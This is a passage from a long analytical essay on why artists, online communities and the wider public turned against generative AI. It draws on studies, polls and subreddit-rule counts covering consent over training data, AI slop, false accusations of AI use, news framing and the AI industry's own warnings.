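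A court ruling is unlikely to end the moral dispute. Anthropic's settlement compensated authors for pirated copies, but under Alsup's reasoning, a company that bought and scanned one copy of each book would owe the authors nothing more. That would not satisfy authors who believe companies should ask their permission.

### Why did earlier tools draw so little protest?

DeepDream, GANs, GPT-2 and CLIP were also trained on other people's work without asking permission, so if the ethical objection was sound in 2022, it was already mostly sound in 2015.

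Perhaps early generative AI drew little protest because its results were too weak to replace anyone. This explains much of the reaction among illustrators, since images like the "Pig-Snail" did not threaten their work. But people sometimes protested against weak tools too. Writers at ChooseYourStory were upset about AI Dungeon when the game could barely keep a plot together, and free-software groups objected to the first preview of GitHub Copilot.

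The lack of profit is a less convincing reason for the early welcome. Christie's sold an AI-generated portrait in 2018, and in early 2025 it sold a collection of AI art for more than $700,000. More than 6,000 artists protested against the 2025 sale, according to Scientific American's *People who know more about AI art find it less ethical*. Both sales made money, and a bigger difference was whose work had gone into the pictures. The makers of the 2018 portrait had used about 15,000 portraits from the fourteenth to the twentieth century, most of them by painters long dead, whereas the 2025 protesters objected to the use of living artists' work. The survey by Lovato and colleagues shows that profit does matter to some critics, and the Software Freedom Conservancy cited the sale of Copilot as a reason to act. But Stable Diffusion was free to download, and its makers were among the first that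 artists sued.

Small scale doesn't explain much by itself either. DALL·E mini had an enormous audience in June 2022, and people laughed.

Some experimental evidence suggests that people find AI art less morally acceptable once they learn how it is made. Ionela Bara, who studies how people perceive art, describes in Scientific American three experiments that she and her colleagues ran with 100 people each. In one, everyone saw landscapes and portraits that DALL·E 3 had made in the style of the Spanish painter Joaquín Sorolla. Half also read a short text explaining that such a program learns from a large collection of art images with descriptions, including artists' names. Those who had read it found the pictures just as attractive but less morally acceptable, especially as a source of money or prestige. In another experiment, telling people that some works had been exhibited, sold or praised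 did not reverse this effect.

The explanation did not mention consent, so people seem to have raised the objection on their own. They may also have guessed from the text and the questions that the researchers were interested in moral doubts. Still, the result fits the protest at DeviantArt, which Lin traces to artists realising that their work was training data by default.

The early adopters who shared CLIP notebooks, though, knew roughly how the model was trained and still enjoyed using it, so ignorance can't explain their enthusiasm.

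I think a better explanation is that people objected once they learned that a product contained something of their own. ChooseYourStory's writers found their characters' names in a game. Artists found their pictures in LAION-5B and their names in other people's prompts. By contrast, nobody could recognise a photograph of their dog in a DeepDream image. Quality matters too, since a model has to be fairly good before anyone can recognise a particular artist's style in its output.

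Some people had also reacted quietly before 2022. Lin cites research by Peukert and others on Unsplash, a stock photo site that released 25,000 of its users' pictures for AI research in the summer of 2020. Photographers whose pictures were included then uploaded 40 per cent fewer new ones and were more likely to leave the site, and the professional and popular ones reacted most. So some of the early calm may only have been an absence of public argument.

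### Is the opposition a moral conviction?

Psychologists distinguish practical objections, which should weaken if the drawbacks shrink or the benefits grow, from moral convictions, which should persist regardless. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* reports four studies of whether Americans' objections to AI are practical or moral.

For *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, researchers asked representative samples about several uses of AI. Depending on the use, between 6 and 44 per cent of people opposed it outright. Most of these opponents gave answers typical of a moral conviction. They said they would object whatever the consequences, and that the use was as wrong in small amounts as in large ones and wrong for everyone everywhere. An earlier version of the paper names art, companionship and legal work as the uses whose opponents mostly disregarded risks and benefits.

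People who moralised one use of AI tended to moralise the others, which suggests a general feeling about AI more than separate judgements about each use. When asked for their reasons, they usually gave practical ones. After 75 and 573 days, the researchers gave some of the same people a task in which using AI would help them. People used AI 42 per cent less for each standard deviation higher they had scored on moralisation.

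This study, which followed the same people for over a year and a half, is some of the best evidence that opposition to AI isn't just a matter of weighing benefits and harms. Its findings fit American polls, in which chatbot use rose but approval didn't. They could also explain why a good answer about water use rarely persuades anyone.

But indifference to benefits is to be expected from someone whose complaint is about rights. A person who thinks a company wrongly took artists' work won't change their mind on hearing that the product is useful, though they might if the company asked permission and paid. Their indifference therefore doesn't show that they are unreasonable or that no concession would help.

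The general feeling against generative AI is harder to explain by objections to copying pictures, because those should not make people object to AI companions. Perhaps most of the public has a vaguer moral discomfort than artists do. The artists in *ORIBA* who banned AI pictures from their forums but tolerated chatbots were certainly distinguishing between uses.

Bara concludes that people learn their moral resistance to AI over time. In her third experiment, people with no special knowledge of AI quickly sorted pictures and words such as "good" and "bad", and showed no strong automatic preference for human art over AI art. If she is right, moral conviction may better explain why opposition lasts than why it started.

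### Would consent or payment change critics' minds?

Nobody seems to have tested this on critics. The closest experiment, by Wang and colleagues, varied the price of wall art and the terms for the artist. People valued a picture more if the artist received a royalty each time someone used the style, but a flat fee for training had no clear effect. They also valued pictures more when the AI had used no named artist's style, and 87 per cent agreed that artists deserve fair compensation when AI uses their style. However, the participants were ordinary shoppers on a research panel, and many may never have objected to AI art.

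Beginners in *Exploring Opportunities to Support Novice Visual Artists' Inspiration and Ideation* (2025) linked their willingness to use AI features to permission and payment, and wanted to see where the data came from. What people say they would accept is weaker evidence than what they do when a company offers it. Adobe has advertised its Firefly generator since 2023 as trained on licensed and public-domain pictures. That should have made it a good test, but nobody appears to have measured whether critics of Midjourney think better of Firefly.

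A proper experiment would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could show critics the same generator and pictures, and randomly tell each critic that the generator's makers had copied the training data, licensed it, promised royalties or handed the project to a non-profit. If attitudes hardly differed between the groups, consent would probably not be what most critics care about. Going by the 252 artists' answers, critics might respond about as well to the non-profit as to royalties.

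## Did the volume of AI-generated material turn people against it?

One explanation is that people turned against generative AI because its output made the places where they gather worse. Even if the questions of consent and payment were settled, a forum for watercolours could still fill up with pictures that took ten seconds each to make. Members would have more to scroll past and less reason to trust what they saw, and the volunteers who run the forum would have more to sort.

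The volume explanation fits hobbyists, such as the *Twin Peaks* fans, better than fear of losing work does. It also explains how someone can use AI all day and still hate seeing it everywhere else. It is weakest on timing, because it requires that a lot of AI-generated material appeared before people became angry.

### How "slop" got its name

"Slop" meant soft mud in the 1700s, then food waste and rubbish, according to Merriam-Webster's *2025 Word of the Year* (2025). *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026) reports that in the 2010s, people on 4chan and similar forums used it for films and other entertainment they considered lazy and interchangeable. In *Word*, a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, O'Toole (2024) found it applied to AI output in *Rolling Stone* in January 2024. On 6 May, a user of X called deepfates predicted that "slop" would become the term for unwanted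 AI material, as "spam" had for unwanted email.

Two days later the programmer Simon Willison took up the comparison in *Slop is the new name for unwanted AI-generated content* (2024). He described himself as a big proponent of language models but said it was rude to share unchecked AI output with people who hadn't asked for it. His example was a Microsoft travel guide that recommended the Ottawa Food Bank to tourists.

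Cambridge Dictionary added the AI sense of "slop" in June 2025. Merriam-Webster made "slop" its word of the year in December. *The Economist* chose it too, according to Axios' *"Slop" to the top* (2025), and Australia's Macquarie Dictionary chose "AI slop". The American Dialect Society chose "slop" in January 2026. Zimmer (2026), in *2025 Word of the Year is "slop"*, noted that "AI slop" had been a nominee a year earlier, but that people now understood the word without "AI" in front.

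The name caught on in 2024 and 2025, starting about 18 months after the protests at DeviantArt and the ban on AI answers at Stack Overflow. People can resent something before they have a word for it, but the timing suggests that the complaint became widespread in those years and probably didn't start the revolt.

Many people liked AI slop. Merriam-Webster's editors wrote that "People found it annoying, and people ate it up." *Why Slop Matters* (2026) argues that people collectively want more content than humans can supply, and that critics have dismissed other popular forms before coming round to them. These points are a good answer to the claim that nobody wants slop, but they are less useful to members of a watercolour forum, who joined to look at something else.

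### What subreddit rules show

*AI Rules?* collected the published rules of more than 300,000 subreddits in July 2023 and again in November 2024. The researchers used a language model to find the rules about AI, after checking its judgement against their own. The table covers the 227,737 English-language subreddits that appeared in both collections.

| Subreddits with a rule about AI | July 2023 | November 2024 |
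|---|---|---|
| All subreddits | 1,348 (0.6%) | 2,808 (1.2%) |
| The largest 1% | 192 (8.4%) | 390 (17.1%) |

The number of subreddits with AI rules more than doubled in 16 months, but nearly 99 per cent still had none. That figure makes opposition look rarer than it was, because two-thirds of subreddits had published no rules at all. About 4 per cent of those with published rules (2,808 of 71,862) had one about AI. Someone who mostly read large subreddits would have seen AI rules much more often.

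About 55 per cent of the AI rules were outright bans, and 57 per cent concerned images or art. The most common reasons moderators gave were low quality (13 per cent of rules), inauthenticity (12 per cent) and low effort (11 per cent). They cited ethics in only 3 per cent. These figures fit the volume explanation, but moderators gave no reason for at least four rules in ten, and they may find a rule against low effort easier to enforce than one based on copyright. One rule, for example, consisted of "No AI" and a link to a fundraiser for protecting artists.

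Some of the rules also have little to do with the backlash. Celebrity subreddits made up 18 per cent of the subreddits with AI rules, and most of their rules were about faked photographs, apparently including ones that people had edited by hand.

Nobody seems to have repeated the count since November 2024. Later work describes the kinds of rules but not how common they are. Liu and colleagues found creative subreddits that allow each member one AI post a week, and found that r/aiArt forbids members to question whether a picture is AI-made. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) reports that Yelp bans AI-written reviews and that the publishing site Medium allows articles written entirely by AI but does not promote them.

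### A flood, or the expectation of one?

One count suggests that AI pictures were a small share of the images posted to art forums. *Examining the Prevalence and Dynamics of AI-Generated Media in Art Subreddits* covers 57 art subreddits, 24 of which banned AI pictures. The researchers searched posts and comments for AI terms, then used a language model to pick out posts whose author said the picture was AI-made or where a commenter suspected it was. Together, these made up 0.49 per cent of image posts in 2022 and 2023.

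The researchers did not test whether any picture was AI-made, so the count includes false suspicions and misses any AI pictures that nobody suspected. But even if nine in ten AI pictures had gone unnoticed, the true share would have been only about 5 per cent.

Posts declared as AI-generated rose from early 2022, peaked in August, when Stable Diffusion came out, and then declined. Suspicions rose sharply around August and stayed high for longer. Either people kept posting AI pictures but stopped admitting it, or members grew more suspicious as the pictures became rarer, and the data don't show which.

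Even a small share of AI posts can feel like an invasion, depending on who makes them. One account made 602 AI posts between January and May 2022. Newcomers to a subreddit made about a quarter of the declared AI posts but only 7 per cent of all image posts. In the subreddits that banned AI, fewer than one in ten newcomers whose first post was an AI picture posted again after a month, compared with nearly a quarter of newcomers in general. Regular members therefore often saw AI pictures from strangers who soon left.

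The same paper cites research by Wei and Tyson, who found that new artworks on the Japanese art site Pixiv increased by 50 per cent after the arrival of AI, with no matching increase in views or comments. If total views stayed the same, the average number of views per picture fell by a third. Artists on Pixiv could reasonably resent the volume of AI pictures even if they didn't dislike the pictures themselves.

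Text-based sites also received large amounts of AI-generated material early on. Stack Overflow's moderators banned ChatGPT's answers in December 2022, within days of the chatbot's release, explaining that thousands of plausible but often wrong answers had overwhelmed the volunteers who checked them. In February 2023 the science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* stopped taking submissions after receiving about 500 machine-written stories and 700 human-written ones that month.

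The first bans had different causes. Stack Overflow and *Clarkesworld* were already overwhelmed, while most art forums had received only a few pictures but expected many more. *AI Rules?* cites earlier interviews in which moderators said they had made their rules after problem posts appeared, but a few bad incidents can be enough to prompt a rule.

### What later measurements show

On Reddit, AI-written text was still uncommon at the end of 2024. La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025), in *Machines in the Crowd?*, ran a detector on nine million long comments from 51 popular subreddits and counted only those it flagged with near certainty. The overall share was marginal, and the highest monthly figures were 8.5 per cent in r/teenagers in February 2023 and 7.7 per cent in r/malefashionadvice that July. A small fraction of users wrote much of the AI text. These comments generally received about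 as many upvotes as human ones, so readers either did not notice them or did not mind.

*Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) found that machine-written comments became no more common in question-and-answer communities than in other communities. This comparison doesn't show how common they are in either group.

The wider web has changed far more. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled 5.1 million pages from a public archive of the web, saved between January 2019 and August 2026. Detectors miss some AI text and flag some human text, and the basic correction for this is

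true share = (flagged share − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate)

If a detector flags 20 per cent of pages, catches 80 per cent of AI text and wrongly flags 3 per cent of human text, the true share of AI-written pages is (20 − 3) ÷ (80 − 3), or about 22 per cent. Visokay and colleagues estimated the false alarm rate largely from pages saved before 2022, when hardly any could have been AI-written, and let the rates vary with the language, length and type of page.

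By August 2026, about 24 per cent of web pages contained text that AI had written or edited. The share was 11.6 per cent on the sites that other important sites link to most and 27.5 per cent on the least connected ones, such as those of small businesses and local clubs. These figures include pages where someone used a chatbot to tidy a paragraph, so not all of the AI text is slop. The study did not count pictures or social media feeds.

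The growth came too late to explain the first hostility. The share of pages with AI text hardly rose before February 2023. It then grew by 4.6 points a year until January 2025 and by 8.1 points a year after that, which makes

4.6 × 1.9 = 9 points, then 8.1 × 1.6 = 13 points

More than half of the increase therefore came after January 2025. American concern about AI jumped between 2022 and 2023, then barely changed as AI-generated material spread across the web. The rise in volume matches the growth of anti-AI forums much better, since r/antiai, the busiest, opened only in March 2025.

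### The unpaid work of checking

AI slop takes little effort to make and a lot to check. *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026), a study of how programmers discuss slop on Reddit and Hacker News, lists this imbalance as one of slop's defining properties, along with superficial competence and ease of mass production. It quotes a complaint that slop is "ripping up the social contract" between open-source maintainers and contributors.

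The maintainers of curl, a free program that billions of devices use to transfer data, had this problem with security reports, for which they paid rewards when people found real flaws. In July 2025 its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote that about a fifth of that year's reports were AI slop, and that about one report in twenty had turned out to describe a real vulnerability. Three or four members of the seven-person team would each spend half an hour to three hours on a report, so one invented flaw could take up 1.5 to 12 hours of their time, while the sender might have spent a minute on it. Curl stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026.

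Stenberg did not object to AI itself. In September 2025 he praised a researcher who had used AI tools to find dozens of real bugs in curl and had checked the results before sending them. His position was therefore very close to Willison's.

Readers also do some of the checking. Members of the subreddit r/RealOrAI judge whether pictures, videos and recordings are genuine and must give reasons when they call something AI-made. The forum grew slowly for years, but 92 per cent of its 7,945 posts came after 13 May 2025, when a bot began helping to run it (*Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May – For Now* (2026)). The journalist Jason Koebler, quoted by Willison, wrote in May 2026 that constantly filtering out AI writing was exhausting.

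Koebler had earlier tried to find out who enjoyed Facebook's strange AI pictures, such as a Jesus made of shrimp. He messaged 300 commenters and got four replies. A moderator of a Facebook group for spotting AI told him that most of the comments were probably automated too. If so, fewer people liked these pictures than their popularity suggested.

### Accusing people who had used no AI

Mistakes like the one Ben Moran said r/Art had made are hard to avoid when people try to spot AI pictures by eye. Shen, Carrera and colleagues (2026), in *But Can You Draw It Live?*, cite an experiment in which 12,500 people were right only about 62 per cent of the time. Even a very good judge will often accuse the wrong people if AI pictures are rare. Suppose that 50 of 10,000 pictures in a forum are AI-made, and that a member judges both kinds correctly 99 per cent of the time. The member will flag

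50 × 0.99 = 50 AI pictures, and 9,950 × 0.01 = 100 human ones

If AI-made pictures were rare, two accusations in three would be false. If a quarter of the pictures were AI-made, only about 3 per cent of accusations would be false. AI-made pictures seem to have been rare on the art forums of 2022 and 2023, so members probably made many false accusations.

Shen and colleagues studied a Chinese community where people pay artists to draw characters. Artists accused of using AI can defend themselves in a livestreamed drawing bet called an *AI duidu*. The accuser and the artist usually each give an intermediary two or three times the price of the commission. The artist then draws a subject chosen by the accuser, which is often revealed only after the stream starts. Recognised artists and experienced buyers vote on whether the original picture involved AI, and the intermediary pays the winner. In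 one case, 252 of 287 voters decided against the artist.

The test can expose someone who can't draw, but a skilled artist who used AI to save time would pass it, and a nervous artist who didn't use AI might fail. Some artists avoided correcting a line in case viewers found that suspicious, and one set of rules limited bathroom breaks to five minutes. People often took a refusal as a sign of guilt. One of the 17 people interviewed guessed that only ten or twenty artists had ever cleared their names this way. Another thought this was because accusers rarely challenge artists whose work looks sound. The interviews can't settle either point, since only three were with accused artists and none of the bets they covered had ended in the artist's favour.

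Most interviewees still thought the bets were worth having, mainly as a deterrent. Their community worried less about the technology than about paying for hand-drawn work and getting something else. But it had few ways to restore the reputation of someone it had wrongly accused. One accused artist reported the online abuse to the police, who opened a case.

The YouTuber Benn Jordan wrote in *Not Everything is AI Art* in October 2026 that for about two years viewers had accused him of using AI art in every video, once because of a font. He admitted that he had missed a couple of AI pictures among the images he had licensed. For his latest video he hired a comic-book illustrator, and commenters called that work AI too. Jordan explained how they had made it, but gave only the illustrator's first name because a full credit might have harmed the illustrator's reputation.

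## Did news coverage and the industry's own warnings change opinion?

Most people who dislike generative AI learned about its problems secondhand, often from the news, rather than by searching a training dataset for their own pictures or clearing slop out of a forum. Coverage could have spread the objections of a few thousand artists to millions of people with nothing at stake, or created worries that few people had before.

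It could have done this partly through framing, the choice of which aspect of a subject to stress. Framing can change an opinion without adding a new fact. Political scientists often represent an opinion as a weighted sum:

opinion = (weight₁ × value₁) + (weight₂ × value₂) + …

Each value is how good or bad a person finds one aspect of the subject, and each weight is how much that aspect currently counts. Suppose someone scores AI pictures +2 for being fun and −3 for their effect on artists. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the opinion is 1.4 − 0.9 = +0.5. After a month of stories about angry illustrators, the weights might be 0.3 and 0.7, which makes the opinion 0.6 − 2.1 = −1.5. The person still thinks AI pictures are as fun and as bad for artists as before.

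Coverage can also follow opinion. In October 2022 CNN tweeted a story about artists who had found their work in training data, with the words "Now they're furious". CNN was reporting existing anger, though the story may then have angered some readers.

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) points out that news coverage influences people most when a technology is new and they have little experience of it. Coverage should therefore have influenced the general public more than it influenced people who spent 2021 making pictures with CLIP notebooks.

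### What the news was like

*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) examined 208 articles about AI published in *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal* from July 2021 to June 2022, just before commercial image generators appeared. Benefits dominated in 46 per cent of the articles and drawbacks in 37 per cent. The most common complaint, made in 53 per cent, was that AI didn't work well enough. Only five articles mentioned mass job losses.

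Coverage in these papers had also been falling since 2019. When AI Dungeon players revolted and free-software groups first objected to GitHub Copilot, newspapers were writing less about AI and often describing it as somewhat disappointing.

The launch of ChatGPT changed that. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, collected 5,846 articles that mentioned AI from 18 heavily visited free news sites, covering the six months before the launch and the six months after. The monthly average rose from 132 to 842. They used a program to label the situations that each sentence about AI described, such as a warning or a risk. The share of articles with at least one label related to danger rose from 37.7 to 44.8 per cent, so the number of such articles per month went from

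132 × 0.377 = 50 to 842 × 0.448 = 377

If the share of alarming stories had stayed at 37.7 per cent, there would still have been 317 of them. Readers saw far more alarming stories about AI mainly because coverage of AI had grown so much.

Part of the rise in the share of articles with a danger label came from articles in the second period mentioning AI a third more often, which gave each one more chances to receive the label. But danger labels also grew from 1.76 to 2.19 per cent of all labels, which longer discussions of AI can't explain.

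Ryazanov and colleagues then had two people read 400 of the sentences about danger, half from each period. AI was the source of the danger in about a third of the earlier sentences and about two-thirds of the later ones. Sentences about vague threats from AI roughly doubled, and more sentences mentioned fraud and cheating.

Studies of overall tone found much more positive coverage. Reitis-Munstermann, Kotseva and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the European Parliament, used software to classify 293,729 mainstream articles from January 2022 to July 2025. Positive articles were the largest group throughout, and fewer than 30 per cent were negative. *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (2024) found mostly neutral or positive coverage in 24,827 articles, though the tone was more reserved on regulation and security. *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative*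 covers 20,581 headlines from August 2024 to July 2025, of which 18.3 per cent were positive and 5.1 per cent negative. Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* reviews mostly earlier research that criticised journalists for being too friendly to the industry.

Both sets of results can be right. Many of the positive headlines that Reitis-Munstermann and colleagues describe were about investment and prizes for start-ups. An illustrator could be horrified to read that investors had put another billion dollars into image generators, but the software would classify the article as positive. The search also probably missed many stories about the dispute over AI images, because it looked for phrases such as "generative AI" and "large language model" near the top of each article, but not for "ChatGPT", "Midjourney" or "AI art".

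### Coverage and the dates of the revolts

The timing suggests that news coverage did not cause the first revolts. Mainstream coverage stayed below 1,000 articles a month throughout 2022 and was twelve times higher by June 2023, according to a count by Reitis-Munstermann and colleagues. Columbia Journalism Review dates the surge in online coverage of ChatGPT to January and February 2023. By then Newgrounds had banned AI pictures, DeviantArt's members had protested, and Stack Overflow had banned ChatGPT's answers.

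The amount of news coverage doesn't match the later changes in opinion well either. The number of mainstream articles had nearly halved by March 2025, when r/antiai opened. Game developers' opinions worsened most between the 2025 and 2026 surveys.

The national polls fit the news explanation better, since American worry about AI jumped between 2022 and 2023, as news coverage increased, and then levelled off. The public could have been responding to the news while artists and programmers responded to what was happening on their own sites. Artists also read trade blogs and each other's posts, which none of these studies counted.

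### Experiments with framing

*Artists or art thieves?* (Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues, 2024) reports a framing experiment run between 8 and 18 December 2022, during the arguments over DeviantArt and Lensa. The researchers randomly assigned 1,035 Americans to five groups of about 200. Four groups each saw one real tweet, and the fifth saw none. Everyone then answered questions about AI art on a scale from 0 to 4.

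| Tweet | Change in support for AI art, compared with no tweet |
|---|---|
| The founder of an AI image company calls AI art "real art" | +0.23 |
| An artist is "extremely concerned" about a new image generator | −0.28 |
| CNN reports artists' anger about training | −0.16 (could be chance) |
| *The New York Times* reports both sides of a quarrel over an art prize | −0.08 (could be chance) |

A change of −0.28 is equivalent to 28 people in every 100 moving one step down the scale, for example from mild support to neutrality. That is a fair amount for one tweet. The balanced tweet had no clear effect, which is consistent with earlier research in which competing frames cancelled each other out.

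The tweets had much less effect on what people believed would happen to artists. Across the sample of Americans, surveyed in December 2022, 47 per cent already agreed that image generators would steal artists' styles, and 51 per cent that they would take artists' jobs. The artist's tweet seems to have made people give these beliefs more weight, as the weighted sum predicts. Even so, 36 per cent supported the development of image generators and only 20 per cent opposed it, so many of those who expected harm to artists did not oppose the tools.

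Shorter messages have less effect. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) showed people a single sentence about AI, with or without pictures. Support for developing AI was 59 per cent after a hopeful sentence, 55 per cent after a frightening one and 58 per cent with neither.

For *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 97 people excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards, these readers had a lower opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. The results for society were about 147,000 times more likely if opinion had changed than if it hadn't, a ratio that measures the strength of the evidence for a change, not its size. Expectations about AI replacing human workers did not measurably change. In the same experiment, 718 other people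 read neutral explanations of AI, some of which described it in human terms, such as saying that it "thinks". That wording made little or no difference.

The largest shift came from a Harvard talk on the risk that AI could destroy humanity. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience's median estimate of that risk, if AI development continued unimpeded, rose from 50 to 70 per cent. People who already knew the subject changed their estimates less. The audience was hardly typical, since half of them already put the risk at 50 per cent or more before the talk.

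None of these experiments tested how long the effects lasted. Brewer and colleagues note that earlier research on single messages had mixed results, and that repetition might strengthen an effect while opposing messages might wipe it out. A short-term shift in opinion after reading a tweet is weak evidence for or against an effect from three years of headlines.

One survey came closer to measuring the effect of following the news. *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, by Brewer, Bingaman and others, found that, before ChatGPT, people who followed technology news became more supportive of AI. In December 2022, those who followed it very closely scored 0.69 points higher on support for AI art than those who ignored it, but also 0.42 points higher on the belief that AI art would harm artists.

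### Hearing more and worrying more

Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) shows that the share of American adults who had heard or read "a lot" about AI rose from 26 per cent in December 2022 to 48 per cent in February 2026. The table also shows the share who were more concerned than excited about AI.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heard or read a lot about AI | 26% | 33% | 40% | 47% | 48% |
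| More concerned than excited | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |

Between 2022 and 2023, awareness of AI grew by 7 points and worry about it by 14. Over the next three years, awareness grew by another 15 points, but worry didn't change. If hearing about AI reliably made people worry, worry should have risen further during those years.

ChatGPT could have raised both awareness and worry. It appeared two weeks before the 2022 survey, and over the following months it gave people a lot to read about and a program to try. Worry may also lead people to read more about AI. The two lines are national averages, so the people who heard more need not be the ones who became worried. Pew also dropped its definition of AI from the awareness question in 2026, so the last figure isn't strictly comparable with earlier ones.

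Wilkins (2026), in *The More People Learn About AI*, concludes from a poll by Bentley University and Gallup that learning about AI turned people against it. The share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31 to 39 per cent between 2025 and 2026, while the share who felt knowledgeable about AI reached 70 per cent, six points more than in 2024. But Wilkins also writes that attitudes had been improving until 2025. If so, people were also learning about AI while their opinion of it was improving.

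*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of attitude studies, cites an American survey from 2024 in which people who felt they knew more about AI were more positive about it. Another study in the review linked reading AI news to both trust and fear.

### The industry's own warnings

The heads of AI companies gave journalists frightening predictions to report. In May 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of human extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years.

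In *The AI Industry Has Fumbled Its Public Image*, Tangermann (2026) argues that AI companies had an attractive story, in which AI does the drudgery and people do what they love, but spoiled it with "fearmongering and out-of-touch outbursts". He cites a Pew poll in which 71 per cent of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years and 5 per cent expected it to create more.

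The industry's own warnings may have hurt it more than its critics did. People can dismiss an illustrator's prediction as self-interest, but a company that predicts harm from its own product seems to be speaking against its interests. The industry had also been the press's best source of good news. Vicsek and colleagues found that benefits dominated in 71 per cent of articles that quoted only people invested in the AI product under discussion, compared with 12 per cent of those that quoted no such people.

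The timing only partly supports the argument that news coverage and the industry's warnings changed opinion. Ryazanov and colleagues found that warning language became three times as common after ChatGPT's launch, but their data end on 31 May 2023, one day after the extinction statement came out. In December 2022, half of Americans already expected image generators to take artists' jobs. Amodei's prediction about office jobs came shortly before Pew's 2025 survey, and national worry rose by only two points in the following year.

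Worry among adults under 30, the people who apply for entry-level jobs, did rise by eight points that year. They may have believed Amodei, and they may also have noticed how their own job applications were going, since employment of young Americans in occupations exposed to AI was already falling behind.

Warnings about jobs probably hurt opinion of AI more than warnings about catastrophe did. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about catastrophe made people more afraid of catastrophe, but people remained more worried about present problems, which included biased decisions and lost jobs, according to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*. The Centre for Future Generations'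 *From catastrophic to concrete* argues from similar evidence that campaigners should talk more about harms close to home and less about extinction, because talking about extinction has not produced lasting public action.

A direct test would show people the same prediction about jobs, attributed at random to a chief executive, a union leader or an academic. None of these experiments did that, so it remains a plausible guess that the industry's warnings hurt opinion of AI more because they came from the industry.

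### Were the warnings sincere?

Some of the people who gave these warnings had been worried for a long time, so keeping quiet was not as simple a choice as Tangermann's word "fearmongering" implies. In February 2015, months before he helped to found OpenAI and with no chatbot to advertise, Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Academics such as Yoshua Bengio, who had no such product to sell, also signed the 2023 statement.

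Critics have replied that a warning can be good advertising, because a program that might end the world sounds powerful, and that strict rules would burden small competitors more than OpenAI. Both points could be true even if the warning is sincere.

The warnings about jobs are easier to check, and the evidence is mixed. Payroll records of young American workers partly support Amodei's warning, while Danish records showed almost no effect on pay or hours by the end of 2024. A company that expected mass job losses and hid it would have deserved more anger than one that warned the public.

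Even sincere warnings hurt the companies. Someone who believes the warnings has a reason to want the companies to stop, and someone who doesn't has a reason to distrust them. The warnings seem unlikely to have made either group like the industry more.

### News organisations have interests too

Several companies that report on AI have business deals with AI companies, lawsuits against them, or both. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and in 2025 it agreed to license its articles to Amazon. News Corp, which owns *The Wall Street Journal*, signed a licensing deal with OpenAI in May 2024, and a few months later two of its companies sued Perplexity, an AI search firm. *The Washington Post* partnered with OpenAI in 2025.

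Reporters have their own stake in generative AI because chatbots can write articles. Around the time coverage surged in early 2023, BuzzFeed announced that it would use ChatGPT to create content, according to Columbia Journalism Review.

These interests conflict. A publisher suing over training data gains if readers think of training as theft, while one that sells its archive to AI companies has a reason to avoid antagonizing them. Editors usually work separately from the people who sign such deals, but readers can't easily check how well that separation holds.

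However, the papers' coverage already differed before the lawsuits and licences, so these can't have caused those differences. In the year that Vicsek and colleagues studied, costs dominated in 50 per cent of *The Washington Post*'s articles about AI, 43 per cent of *The New York Times*'s and 27 per cent of *The Wall Street Journal*'s. To find out whether the lawsuits and licences have affected coverage since, researchers could code each paper's articles from before and after its deal or lawsuit, and compare the change with papers that had neither.

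## How did particular companies and public figures affect opinion?

Some critics seem to dislike the owners of generative AI more than the technology. AI Dungeon's players queued for a rival story-writing tool when they fell out with its developer, Latitude. Chad Whitacre found an AI coding agent intoxicating but was unhappy partly because "a budding megacorp" owned it. If many critics are like them, opinion should vary between companies that sell similar tools, and critics should be willing to switch from one provider to another.

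### OpenAI's change of purpose

When Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015, they promised research "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit arm, whose first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in. In March 2023 it released GPT-4 without revealing the model's size or training data. In October 2025 it turned the business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. The original non-profit owns about a quarter of it.

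The Washington Times (2026) attributed some of the public's souring on OpenAI to this change. It also reported Musk's argument, in his lawsuit against OpenAI, that the company had abandoned its mission. Musk owned a competitor by then, so he had his own reasons to say this.

OpenAI's creation of a for-profit arm doesn't explain the artists' revolt well. The arm was nearly two years old when the company released CLIP, and hobbyists still happily built their notebooks on CLIP. In late 2022, much of the artists' anger was directed at Stability AI, which had never been a non-profit. Programmers and researchers who had followed OpenAI from the start are more likely to have felt betrayed by the change.

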